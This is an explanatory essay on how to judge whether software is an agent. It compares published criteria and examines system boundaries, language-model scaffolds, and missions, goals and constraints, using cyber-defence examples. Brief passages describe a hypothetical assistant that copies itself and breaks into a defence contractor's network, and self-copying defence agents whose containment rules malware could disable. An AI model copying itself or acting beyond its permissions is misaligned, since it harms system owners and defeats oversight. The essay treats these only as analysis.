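# How to judge whether software is an agent: mission, goals, constraints, proactivity and autonomy

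## What the word agent means in software, and the main lists of criteria

In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts on it over time to pursue goals. Some agents are robots, but most systems now called agents are software, from background programs that monitor a mailbox to office assistants that run on large language models. Researchers have used the word since the 1970s but have never agreed on the exact criteria a system must meet to be called an agent.

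The difficulty is that an ordinary program also takes input and produces output. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, recall that when they told colleagues they worked on autonomous agents, the colleagues would reply that agents sounded just like computer programs and ask how they differed. The oldest uses of the word do not help much. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the term's first indexed publication to a 1973 paper on a model of computation whose basic unit was "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Most later criteria would exclude something that acts on cue from a script.

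The label affects how people use a product. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a user study in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what they had to do themselves, and some misjudged when a person had to take over. Researchers have a related problem, because two teams may both report results for "agents" after testing systems with very little in common.

### Two senses of the word

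Franklin and Graesser reviewed about a dozen definitions of "agent" then in use and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They found two everyday meanings of the word behind these definitions. An agent can be someone who acts, or someone who acts in place of another with permission. Because anyone who acts in place of another is also acting, they set out to define acting and left permission aside.

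*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) connects the plain sense of *agent* to the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and the sense of acting for another to law and economics, where the person who gives the agent its task is the principal. Software can fit one sense without the other. Franklin and Graesser count computer viruses as a class of software agent, though a virus has no permission from the owner of the machine it infects. A payroll program is authorized to pay wages but may do nothing more than run a fixed procedure when called.

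Both senses appear in current company definitions, which Lassiter and Bent compare. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes acting for a principal. Anthropic's definition covers language models that direct their own processes and tool use and keep control over how they accomplish a task, but it doesn't mention a principal. A product could meet either definition without meeting the other.

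### Environment, percept, action, state and plan

Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) define, in plain language, five terms that make the criteria easier to compare. The definitions appear in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, a NATO research group's specification for defensive software.

It is safer to define the environment as everything outside the system that the system can perceive or affect, rather than only what it can perceive, because software can affect things it cannot perceive. For example, it may send a message and never learn the result. For a program guarding a vehicle's computers, the environment includes the hardware and software it runs on, the vehicle, any enemy malware, the people who communicate with it and the other agents it can find.

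A percept is a piece of information the agent gets about the environment, such as a change to the file system or a signal that somebody has touched a fake web page planted as a trap. An action is anything the agent can do to the environment, including sending a message to a person. Kott and colleagues give the examples of checking the integrity of the file system, creating a fake password file with an alarm attached, and moving a suspicious file into a sandbox, an isolated space where the file can run without doing harm.

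The state is the values of the environment's attributes at a given moment, such as which files have changed, which programs are running and which connections are open. An agent rarely knows the state fully or accurately, so it has to infer part of it from percepts. A plan is a sequence or branching graph of actions that the agent generates to turn the current state into one it prefers. Plans can contain limits on timing or conditions, such as running a file in the sandbox and quarantining it if it tries to contact other machines.

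None of these words separates agents from other programs, because timesheets can be the percepts of a payroll program and payslips its actions. The lists of criteria are meant to make that distinction.

### Five lists

The broadest definition comes from the standard textbook of the field, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In a chapter of that book, Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, call an agent anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A software agent's sensors take in keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and its actuators write files, send packets and display things on a screen. Its behaviour is then a mathematical function from histories of percepts to actions:

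f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A is the set of available actions. Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The function gives "suck" if the latest percept is "left square, dirty" and "move right" if it is "left square, clean".

Nearly every program computes some function of this form, as Franklin and Graesser complained. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent, and the word doesn't distinguish agents from other software. Benthall and Clark note that the textbook also gives a narrower account, in which agents differ from mere programs by operating under autonomous control, perceiving their environment, persisting for a long time, adapting to change and taking on goals. But people usually quote the perceives-and-acts definition, and it is the best starting point because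 it has so few requirements.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, ask for four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there
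- proactivity: it does more than respond, and shows goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative

They call this the weak notion of agency and suggest picturing a UNIX background process with these properties. A stronger notion, common among AI researchers of the time, adds concepts that people normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. The definition of proactivity combines having a goal with starting the activity, but a system can have one without the other. A route planner, for example, searches for the shortest path but doesn't begin until somebody types in a destination.

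Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. A designer may have built in the goals that make up this agenda. The last condition is the important addition to Russell and Norvig's definition, which requires a path from percepts to actions but not a path back from actions, through the environment, to later percepts.

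Guarino's *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, written for people who study cyber conflict, gives six traits of an agent. The first four come from Franklin and Graesser: an agent belongs to a particular environment, interacts with it through sensors and actuators, acts toward a goal and keeps going over time. Guarino does not explicitly keep their condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. Guarino adds two traits, an internal model of the environment that includes the goal and some measure of preference, and the ability to learn and so revise that model. Guarino knew of no agent outside classified work that met all six.

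The most demanding list, also for cyber defence, comes from Alexander Kott's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (2023). Kott holds that a proper agent should have a specific mission, meaning a task somebody assigns to it, with corresponding goals and constraints. It should have the skills the mission requires, including perceiving, planning and adapting to success or failure. It should also be proactive and autonomous, meaning that it does not rely on an external source "to initiate or control its activity". This typically requires a knowledge base and memories of what it has done, and often some ability to learn from experience. Finally, the agent should be safe, trustworthy and robust.

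Two features of this list affect its use as a test of whether software is an agent. First, the assigned mission brings back the sense of acting for another that Franklin and Graesser had set aside. Second, Kott writes "should" throughout because the list describes a good defender, so software can fall short of it and still be an agent. Deceptive malware is untrustworthy, for example, but the AICA report still calls malware an agent.

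The table shows what each list requires. A dash means the list does not include the condition. The last two rows give the results for a payroll program and a thermostat.

| Condition | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings | Franklin and Graesser | Guarino | Kott |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives an environment and acts on it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Its actions affect its later percepts | – | – | yes | – | – |
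| Keeps going over time | – | implied | yes | yes | implied |
| Pursues goals | – | yes | yes | yes | yes, within an assigned mission |
| Keeps to constraints | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Starts its own activity | – | yes | implied | – | yes |
| Acts without outside control | – | yes | yes | implied | yes |
| Communicates with other agents | – | yes | optional | – | – |
| Has a world model or stored knowledge | – | – | – | yes | typically |
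| Learns | – | – | optional | yes | in many cases |
| Payroll program | agent | not an agent | not an agent | not an agent | not an agent |
| Thermostat | agent | not an agent | agent | not an agent | not an agent |

### The payroll program and the thermostat

Franklin and Graesser repeatedly use a payroll program to test other people's definitions of an agent, asking whether each one excludes it. The program reads hours and rates of pay, works out what each employee is owed, and issues payments. It is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition but fails Franklin and Graesser's for two reasons. Its output does not normally affect what it senses later, because this month's payslips do not determine next month's timesheets. It also does not persist, since it runs once and then, as they put it, "goes into a coma" until it is called again.

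A simple timer removes only one of the two objections to calling a payroll program an agent. Franklin and Graesser consider a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. The timer gives the program some continuity and, on a generous reading, lets it start its own activity, but the payslips still don't affect the timesheets. Many payroll systems do, however, read back the year's running totals, which they wrote the month before. This meets the feedback condition only if reading the totals counts as sensing the effects of earlier actions. That depends on whether the file of totals belongs to the program or to its environment, which the definition doesn't settle.

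A thermostat is far simpler, but it meets every part of Franklin and Graesser's definition. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives its entire decision procedure as two rules: if the room is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is all right, turn it off. The heating warms the room, the sensor registers the change, and the next decision depends on the new reading. This loop runs for as long as the device has power, and it serves a goal that the designer built in. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat qualifies, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes.

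Treating a thermostat as an agent fits less well with another part of their paper. They list properties by which people might classify agents and say that every agent under their definition has four of them, including being goal-oriented. They explain goal-oriented as not simply acting in response to the environment, which seems a poor description of a thermostat.

The other lists exclude the thermostat for different reasons. It has no communication language, so it lacks Wooldridge and Jennings's social ability, and the case that it takes the initiative is weak. Guarino requires a world model and learning, and Kott requires planning and adapting, so the thermostat fails both lists. Wooldridge's chapter defines an agent as any computer system in an environment that is capable of autonomous action to meet its design objectives, and the thermostat qualifies. The chapter requires reactivity,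 proactivity and social ability only of an *intelligent* agent, whereas Wooldridge and Jennings required them of any agent in 1995.

Wooldridge's software counterpart to the thermostat is xbiff, a small program that continually checks a user's incoming mail and changes an icon on the screen when there is something unread. Wooldridge counts it as an agent. It is less clear whether xbiff meets Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition, because changing the icon does not affect the mailbox unless one includes the user who notices the icon and opens the mail.

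A program's purpose does not determine whether it is an agent. Franklin and Graesser compare two spell checkers. One runs only when the writer calls it, goes through the document and stops. It is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. The other monitors the writer's typing and corrects errors on the fly, and it might well be an agent.

### What a broad definition is good for

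A definition that counts thermostats, or all programs, as agents may or may not be too broad, depending on what people want to use it for.

Russell and Norvig intend their definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Their example is a pocket calculator, which one could view as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =". The definition allows this description, but it would hardly help anyone understand calculators. The definition becomes useful as the decisions become less trivial, and an engineer can then ask the same questions about a vacuum cleaner and an automated taxi: what does it perceive, what can it do, and how is its success measured? Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the word even more broadly. It counts wind, gravity and a lamp as agents,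 and leaves the modeller to decide whether to assume that a given agent has purposes.

Wooldridge and Jennings discuss a sharper version of this point from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. We can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but the description isn't useful, because we already understand the mechanism and have a simpler account of it. For a complicated system, describing goals and beliefs may be the shortest way to predict what it will do next. On this view, we should ask how much we gain by describing a program as an agent.

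Franklin and Graesser instead wanted a base class that others could subdivide. They compare this to mathematicians defining a topological space very generally and then proving theorems about narrower kinds, such as compact spaces. With the base class defined, people can speak of learning agents, or of mobile agents that learn, and know what the terms include.

These are good reasons for researchers to keep a broad definition, but they are less help to someone who has bought a product and wants to know whether it will act on its own. Bent argues for minimum requirements: an agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, and keep some record of the environment's state from one interaction to the next. A chatbot that only maps inputs to outputs doesn't meet these requirements, and neither does the thermostat. But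 many systems that AI researchers have long called agents would fail too. Lassiter and Bent list "reactive" designs, which work from condition-action rules with no internal picture of the world, among the common agent architectures.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary processes with the formula "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster concedes that the properties usually attributed to agents all have precedents in ordinary software, since long-running services persist and background daemons act without prompting. The formula alone would not exclude a thermostat or a Kubernetes operator, which similarly compares the observed state of a group of computers with a desired state and corrects the difference. Foster excludes such systems because a developer fixed their policy in advance, whereas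 the newer agents work out a course of action at run time.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, find that the label "agent" is applied to everything from systems that answer a single prompt to multi-step customer support systems. They prefer a sliding scale, from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those in which the model writes and runs new code. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a working description of agents as acting "with a degree of autonomy" and adapting to changing inputs, but sets no threshold for either. Regulators have not settled the question either. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, finds that legal definitions confuse what a model can do with how the system around it works.

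Kott's list is useful here because it breaks the vague idea of acting on one's own into conditions that one can check separately. The checks work best in order, starting with what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. Without that boundary, one can't tell what the software perceives or affects, as the payroll program's file of totals shows. The next step is to identify the mission, goals and constraints, and then to look for evidence that the software pursues the goal its description gives it. Who starts the activity and who controls it are separate questions, since a program on a timer can start without a person and then follow a script to the end. Stored knowledge, memory and learning come after that, because their importance depends on what the software has to decide for itself. One can reach a verdict only after these checks. Security tools, which range from virus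 scanners to AI defenders, are a good test of the method.

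## Deciding which system is being judged, and in what environment

A product name rarely refers to just one system. "The scanner" can mean a program file, the program together with the job that starts it every night, or a company's whole setup for finding and repairing weaknesses in its network. These systems differ in what they perceive, what they can change and how long they keep running, so the same criteria can give different results. People who disagree about whether a product is an agent may just be judging different systems.

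### A scanner, its scheduler and its staff

A vulnerability scanner is a program that probes the computers on a network for known weaknesses, such as outdated software. Suppose a scheduler, a small utility in the operating system, starts one at two every morning and gives it a list of addresses. The scanner sends packets to each address, identifies the software running there from the replies, checks it against a database of known flaws, writes a report and exits. During the day the security staff read the report and install patches.

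Judged alone, the scanner does slightly better than the payroll program. The reply to one probe determines which probe comes next, so its actions affect what it senses for the hour or so that a scan lasts. It fails over any longer period, because it stops when the scan ends and nothing in its report changes what it will find the next night. Franklin and Graesser also explain that an agent needs nobody else "to feed it input, or to interpret and use its output", and the scanner depends on others for both.

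With the scheduler inside the boundary, the system runs for months and starts each scan without a call from outside (whether following a timetable counts as proactivity is a separate check). But one night's results still don't affect the next night's scan. If the vendor added a file of past results so that the scanner began with the machines that looked weak last time, the system would have a memory. Writing to that file would still not count as acting on the environment, because the file is inside the boundary. Whether the payroll program acts on its environment when it writes its file of totals likewise depends on where the boundary is drawn.

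With the staff included, the system can act on what the scanner finds. They read the report and patch the machines, and the next scan finds fewer flaws. This larger system has a mission, makes plans, adapts when a patch fails and learns from experience. It also acts without outside control, since the people who control it are now part of it. It meets nearly everything on Kott's list, but the staff are responsible for almost all of that, because the team would still be an agent if it replaced the scanner with a printed checklist.

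*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats an agentic system as humans, agents and an external environment interacting. It makes sense to judge that whole system when asking whether a company's network is getting safer, but not when deciding whether the scanner can run unattended, because we would be crediting the software with its users' judgement.

### A language model, its scaffold and its deployment

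Language models raise the same problem, and here the layers often share a brand name.

The innermost layer is the bare model, which Foster describes as a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses. Its long-term knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers set during training, and only further training can change them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its working memory is the context window, the text it is processing. If someone calls the model twice, the second call includes nothing from the first unless the caller adds it. The model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next. This only slightly resembles feedback, because the model receives its own text and no information about anything outside.

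The scaffold adds tools, stored memory and a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system as an AI agent only if it has a loop in which it plans a step, acts and adapts its strategy to the outcome. The paper acknowledges that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops, so having one does not prove that a system is sophisticated.

A scaffold can greatly change a system's behaviour while the model stays the same. In one case that *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses, explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination in the cooperative card game Hanabi into reasonable play. This is also a reason to be careful when using evidence about the model alone to judge the whole system. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model's answers to questions show how it will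 behave inside a scaffold, where its inputs are much longer and more complex. By the paper's own account, its evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

The outermost layer is the deployed service, with its permissions and the person or organisation it works for. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole configuration as

S = (M, H, E, U)

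where M is the model, H the harness (their word for most of what this account calls the scaffold, plus the handling of credentials), E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Keeping these apart matters because they vary independently. A model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. Zhu and Cai include the environment and the delegator in the unit they analyse, but for applying the criteria both belong outside the boundary. Otherwise, as with the scanner's staff, no outside control would be left to look for.

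The table shows what each layer can meet. Whether a particular product does meet it is a matter for the later checks.

| Condition | Bare model | Model in its scaffold | Deployed service with permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives and acts | text in, text out | yes, through its tools | yes, as far as its permissions reach |
| Its actions affect its later percepts | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps going over time | no | while the loop runs | yes, if the operator keeps it running |
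| Has a mission and constraints | only as words in a prompt | in prompts and code | yes, with permissions as enforceable limits |
| Starts its own activity | no | only if the scaffold includes a trigger | only if the operator sets up a trigger |
| Acts without outside control | no | can choose its own steps | depends on which actions need approval |
| Has stored knowledge | yes, in the weights | yes | yes |
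| Remembers what it has done | no | if the scaffold keeps a record | if the operator lets it keep one |

An evaluator also has to choose between judging a configuration and judging a running copy of it. *AI Identity* (2026) separates the model, the agent (a configured deployment with its prompt and tools) and the workload (one running process), and notes that a single configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. Memory usually belongs to something narrower than the configuration. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues for an even narrower unit, holding that the "quasi-agent" a user talks to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation thread.

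Asking the model where its boundaries lie will not settle which system is being judged. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes experiments on whether models can adopt six accounts of their boundaries, including the weights, a single instance and the scaffolded system. The paper notes that adopting a boundary does not make it the true one.

### The same software in another environment

Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors. In an environment without light, it is not an agent, even though nothing inside it has changed. They conclude that systems are agents or not "with respect to some environment".

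Software has its own versions of the dark room. If a firewall drops every packet the scanner sends, the scanner perceives nothing and affects almost nothing. A language-model service whose administrator has revoked its credentials may keep planning, but its plans no longer change anything outside it. A buyer can easily miss such limits, because a vendor may demonstrate the product on a test network where it can disconnect infected machines, while on the buyer's network it has permission only to read logs and raise alerts.

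The US standards agency NIST treats the environment as the places where a system's actions happen. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that can affect external state, meaning "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". Applying that test requires first deciding what is part of the system. For example, an assistant that writes notes to its own memory file has changed external state only if the file counts as outside the assistant.

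You can't tell much about what is at stake in an environment from how elaborate it looks. Zhu and Cai point out that a vast generated landscape may run in a simulator that someone can reset, while a short command to another program may move money at a real bank.

### Agents inside agents

A boundary can also enclose several agents. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that maintains a UNIX file system and has four parts. Wanderer moves through the directories, Compressor compresses files, Back-Up copies them, and Sleepy puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part can use UNIX commands to sense and to act, has a simple agenda of its own, runs continuously, and affects what it senses next. Each part therefore meets their definition of an agent, and so does Sumpy as a whole.

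The parts can interfere with one another, and Franklin and Graesser ask whether Wanderer is autonomous if Compressor can suppress its actions. They answer that a person in a lift has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous. If Wanderer is the system being judged, Compressor is just part of the environment that limits what it can do.

A system can be an agent even when its parts are not, and a group of agents does not always form a larger agent, so the whole and its parts need to be judged separately. In some layered designs, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts, so no single layer does both. When several scheduling programs arrange a meeting for their users, they share a goal for a while, but the group lacks persistence because the programs then disperse and may never form the same group again.

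The choice of which system to judge has practical consequences for current products. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a research system in which a lead agent assigns searches to subagents working in parallel, then combines their findings. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, and the developers could not tell whether poor queries, the choice of sources or failing tools caused this. Knowing that the whole system was an agent did not help them decide which part to repair.

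In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that goals do not reliably correspond to a model, an instance or a thread. They imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies, and at some point the group breaks into a defence contractor's network. There might be one agent here, or eighteen, or some mixture that cuts across the companies' models.

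Connecting each action to a responsible human is a different task from finding units with stable, coherent goals. The first is enough for a company that wants to know whom to call after an incident, but someone applying the criteria for agents needs to do the second.

### Levels of abstraction and reference frames

So far, drawing the boundary has meant choosing which parts to include. Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and argue that whether something is an agent depends on how we describe it.

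In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define an observable as a variable with a declared set of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, and it determines which questions one can sensibly ask. Wine, for example, can be described at a tasting level, with observables such as acidity and colour, or at a purchasing level, with maker, vintage and price.

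They then define an agent as a system of states and transitions that meets three conditions:

- interactivity: it can change state in response to a stimulus
- autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) defines an agent as interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and holds that each condition makes sense only at a stated level of abstraction, meaning a choice of what to observe about the system. Someone who watches a rock for ten seconds from ten metres away sees no interaction, but over a long period the rock interacts with its surroundings by eroding. Users of a learning program who can't see its code count it as an agent because they observe it responding, acting unprompted and adapting, while those who read the code see a program following fixed rules.

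I would not want a verdict on a security product to change because the vendor published the source code, and the example doesn't require that. The program's learned numbers change whether or not anyone reads the code. Whether its rules change depends on whether those numbers count as part of the rules or only the code does. Floridi and Sanders are right that there is a choice to make, but a user who can read the code and one who can't can make it the same way.

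Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument to four properties that many accounts of agency share. To judge any of them, they argue, an observer must first commit to something that the system itself does not supply:

- To treat the system as an individual, the observer needs a boundary. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, of a person using a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
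- To say that the system is the source of its own actions, the observer needs a set of causal variables, and there are cases in which one plausible set reveals an agent and another does not.
- To say that it has a goal, the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees".
- To say that it adapts, the observer must decide which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

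The paper calls the four commitments together a reference frame, and concludes that agency is always relative to one. The argument is philosophical, and a formal proof is left to later work.

Jiang gives a precise case of what a change of boundary does and does not alter. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that meets situations A and B equally often and has one available action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can't tell the situations apart and predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. If its inability to distinguish them belongs to the agent, the prediction is wrong every time, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the inability belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the prediction is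 exactly right. A standard guarantee for such programs is

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v is the average reward the program will earn, and v* is the best possible average, 0.5. C measures how well the data cover the available actions (here 1), ε is the error from limited data (here 0), and ε_approx is the squared error just described. With the first boundary, the guaranteed average reward is only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, while with the second it is 0.5. Moving the boundary changes this guarantee but not the program's behavior, which earns 0.5 on average either way.

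### Why some descriptions are better than others

The best reply to the relativists is that some descriptions are more useful for prediction than others, which extends Shoham's point about the light switch. Abel and colleagues themselves, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggest choosing a frame by its predictive or explanatory power, though they think it unclear which principles for choosing are defensible. Floridi and Sanders take a firmer position, rejecting the idea that any level of abstraction is acceptable as long as it is explicit, because one can rank levels by how well they use the data and how well they explain and predict.

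In their chess example, you watch a game but see only which column each piece occupies. A rook that moves along its column seems to stand still, and captures appear to happen at random. If you can see the rows too, the ordinary game returns. The column-only description is true, but it hides the game's order.

The same test works on the scanner. If the staff go on holiday for a month, the scans will continue and the flaws will remain, as the description of scanner and scheduler predicts. Someone who thought the scanner itself had the goal of a secure network would expect it to do something about the flaws.

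Prediction doesn't always single out one system, because people want to predict different things. The scanner and scheduler are the right system for forecasting tonight's network traffic, but forecasting how many flaws will remain in June requires including the staff. The remaining relativity seems to me real but fairly mild. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, and courts still fine people for speeding, because everyone understands that the speed is relative to the road. Once the boundary and the other commitments are fixed, whether the software meets a criterion is a question of fact, and wrong answers can be shown to be wrong.

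*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different objection. If an outside agent must separate a system from its environment, another agent must separate that agent from its own environment, and so on without end. This is a serious problem for a theory of how agency arises, but it matters much less to a buyer, who can decide what counts as part of a product without first explaining what makes the buyer an agent.

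### What to write down first

Before applying any criterion, write down four things:

1. The boundary. List everything that counts as part of the system, such as the program and its configuration, the scheduler, the model, the memory files and any people. Let the decision at hand guide the choice. If the decision is whether the software can run unattended, leave the people out.
2. The inputs. List what crosses the boundary from outside and who or what supplies it, including start signals, instructions and approvals.
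3. The outputs. List what the system can change outside the boundary, in the environment where it will actually run and with the permissions it will have there. Mark the outputs that can affect later inputs.
4. The time span. Say whether the judgement covers one call, one run or several months of operation.

The boundary for the nightly scanner might include the scanner, its flaw database and the scheduler, with the network and the staff outside. The inputs are the address list, database updates and replies to probes. The outputs are the probes and the report. Over one month, the report affects later inputs only if the staff act on it.

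The definitions of the system and its environment must stay the same for every criterion. Otherwise, a product in a sales brochure can easily look like an agent because its initiative comes from the scheduler, its reasoning from the model and its ability to adapt from the customer's staff, even though no installed system combines all three. If a second boundary seems just as reasonable, the evaluator should apply all the criteria to it too and report both verdicts.

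## Identifying the mission, the goals and the constraints

After settling the boundary, the evaluator can identify the software's mission, goals and constraints. A mission is the task that a person or organisation assigns to the software. A goal is a state of the world that the software's actions tend to bring about, or a score that they tend to raise. A constraint is a limit on what the software may do in pursuing its goals. Sales descriptions tend to mix the three, as in "keeps your network secure without disrupting your business".

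The nightly scanner's mission, goal and constraints are easy to tell apart. The security team assigns it the mission of finding known weaknesses on the company's machines. Its goal is narrower, to produce a report with an entry for every address on its list. Its constraints might include the hours when it may run, a cap on how fast it sends packets, and the lack of a password for changing the machines it probes. If someone leaves a server off the list, the scanner can reach its goal but fail its mission, because it never checks that server.

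Some designs combine the mission, the goals and the constraints. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) describes the goals of an AICA agent as "the rules that define the mission and the limits of the action". Combining them may suit a builder, because the same people usually supply all of these rules and the software has to consult them together, but it is less useful to an evaluator. When defensive software shuts down a healthy server, the evaluator has to find out whether the software had the wrong goal or lacked a constraint, because the repairs are different.

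The AICA report by Kott and colleagues treats goals and constraints as separate inputs when the agent chooses an action. The component that selects actions receives the proposed response plans, the agent's goals, and a set of "execution constraints and requirements". It removes the steps that don't fit, adds precautionary ones and passes the plan on. The report's example of a constraint is the technical configuration of the environment, which determines what is possible more than what is permitted. A broken cable and a withheld password can both keep a defender away from a server, but only withholding the password reflects a decision about what the defender may do.

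### How a mission becomes a goal

People usually state missions in terms that software can't measure directly. Kott and colleagues give AICA the task of keeping a military platform's computer functions available and intact when malicious code gets in. They leave detecting odd behavior in the vehicle itself to other systems. The evaluator should record such exclusions, since AICA could ignore a vehicle drifting off course because of a worn bearing without failing its mission.

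*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas et al., 2018), the report of a workshop that the same NATO group held in Prague in 2017, shows how a task like this breaks down into smaller ones. It describes an agent whose major goal is to protect its own system of computers. Its minor goals are to resist, detect and respond to adversaries. These break down further into actions that a program can carry out and check, such as stopping a process, restricting connections from an address, or restoring the system to its last known good state.

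Part of the mission can get lost at each step. The workshop report mentions agents that try to minimise the number of machines compromised by malware. This goal is measurable and close to what an owner wants, but switching off every machine would also achieve it. The report also describes gateways, the devices that pass traffic between networks, which may each learn to slow down when traffic from one source suddenly rises. If all of them learn this, they may slow down together in an emergency, when people need the network most, and the network would fail even though each gateway met its own goal.

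It therefore helps to write down the mission in the words of whoever assigned it, and then to look for the goal separately, in the code, the settings, the training objective or the prompt. One can then observe the software to test whether its behaviour follows that goal. The person who assigns the mission need not own the machine the software runs on. Someone who writes a virus, for example, also gives it a mission.

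### The forms a goal can take

The simplest kind of goal is a target state. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment, and represents it as a set of perceivable features of the world. One example is "Restore the last known good state". The software compares the current files and settings with a stored record and stops when they match. We can use a target state to tell whether the software has succeeded, but not which of two failures is better.

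A utility function gives each outcome a number. Designers can turn a target state into a score by measuring how far away it is. Théron and Kott treat the current state of the world as the distance between the world as it is and the world as it should be, and Kott describes the agent's reward function as the distance between goals and achievements. If D(s) is the distance of state s from the target, the software can try to maximise −D(s). Suppose the target is for 200 system files to have their approved contents, and malware has altered three. If D counts the altered files, it is 3, and repairing one lowers it to 2. This count gives the login program and a desktop picture equal weight, so a designer who chooses the distance measure also decides how much each file matters.

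With language models, the goal is often a written instruction, such as "investigate this alert and contain any infected machine". The model has to work out what counts as infected, what containing a machine involves and when the job is finished, because the instruction gives no list of features and no number. Leaving this to the model makes instructions quick to write and lets them cover situations nobody foresaw, but the same words may lead to different targets on different runs. An evaluator needs the whole text, including the developer's standing instructions, which the user may never see.

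Some software has a goal that nobody wrote down. Luck and d'Inverno allow a robot's goal to be implicit in the design of its hardware or software. A thermostat's two rules contain nothing about comfort or even a warm room, so one has to infer its goal from how it works. It is easy to infer too much. The rules support "keep the sensor near the set temperature", but "keep the family comfortable" is the goal of the people who bought the thermostat.

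### The forms a constraint can take

The most dependable constraint is usually to withhold a permission from the software. The workshop report suggests that designers of armed systems could physically separate the lethal functions, so that even a rogue agent could not reach them, and let the learning software control only the non-lethal part. This limit doesn't depend on the software judging the situation correctly. The drawback is that it also blocks the action on the rare occasion when everybody would want it.

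A forbidden action is one that the software is technically able to carry out but that a rule rejects. AICA may copy itself to another computer under exceptional conditions, so it risks spreading too far. Kott and colleagues suggest boundary rules that check whether the agent has left its intended network and, if it has, trigger its removal or self-destruction. They also suggest requiring a certain number of machines on the network to approve a transfer. These rules depend on their checks, so malware that can alter a check can remove the constraint.

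Rules of engagement are more flexible. The term comes from military orders about when soldiers may use force, and here it means the conditions under which the software may take a risky action. The AICA report requires the agent to follow such rules when it deletes or quarantines software, and to weigh the risk against the benefit.

If these rules require an agent to ask before acting, they also have to cover what it does when nobody replies, as a fictional scenario in the report shows. An agent called Blue-17 detects what appears to be malware. Before destroying anything, it asks its command centre for instructions, and then asks two neighbouring agents. No answer comes in time. Because Blue-17 has little confidence in its detection, it isolates the suspected malware in a decoy environment and observes it.

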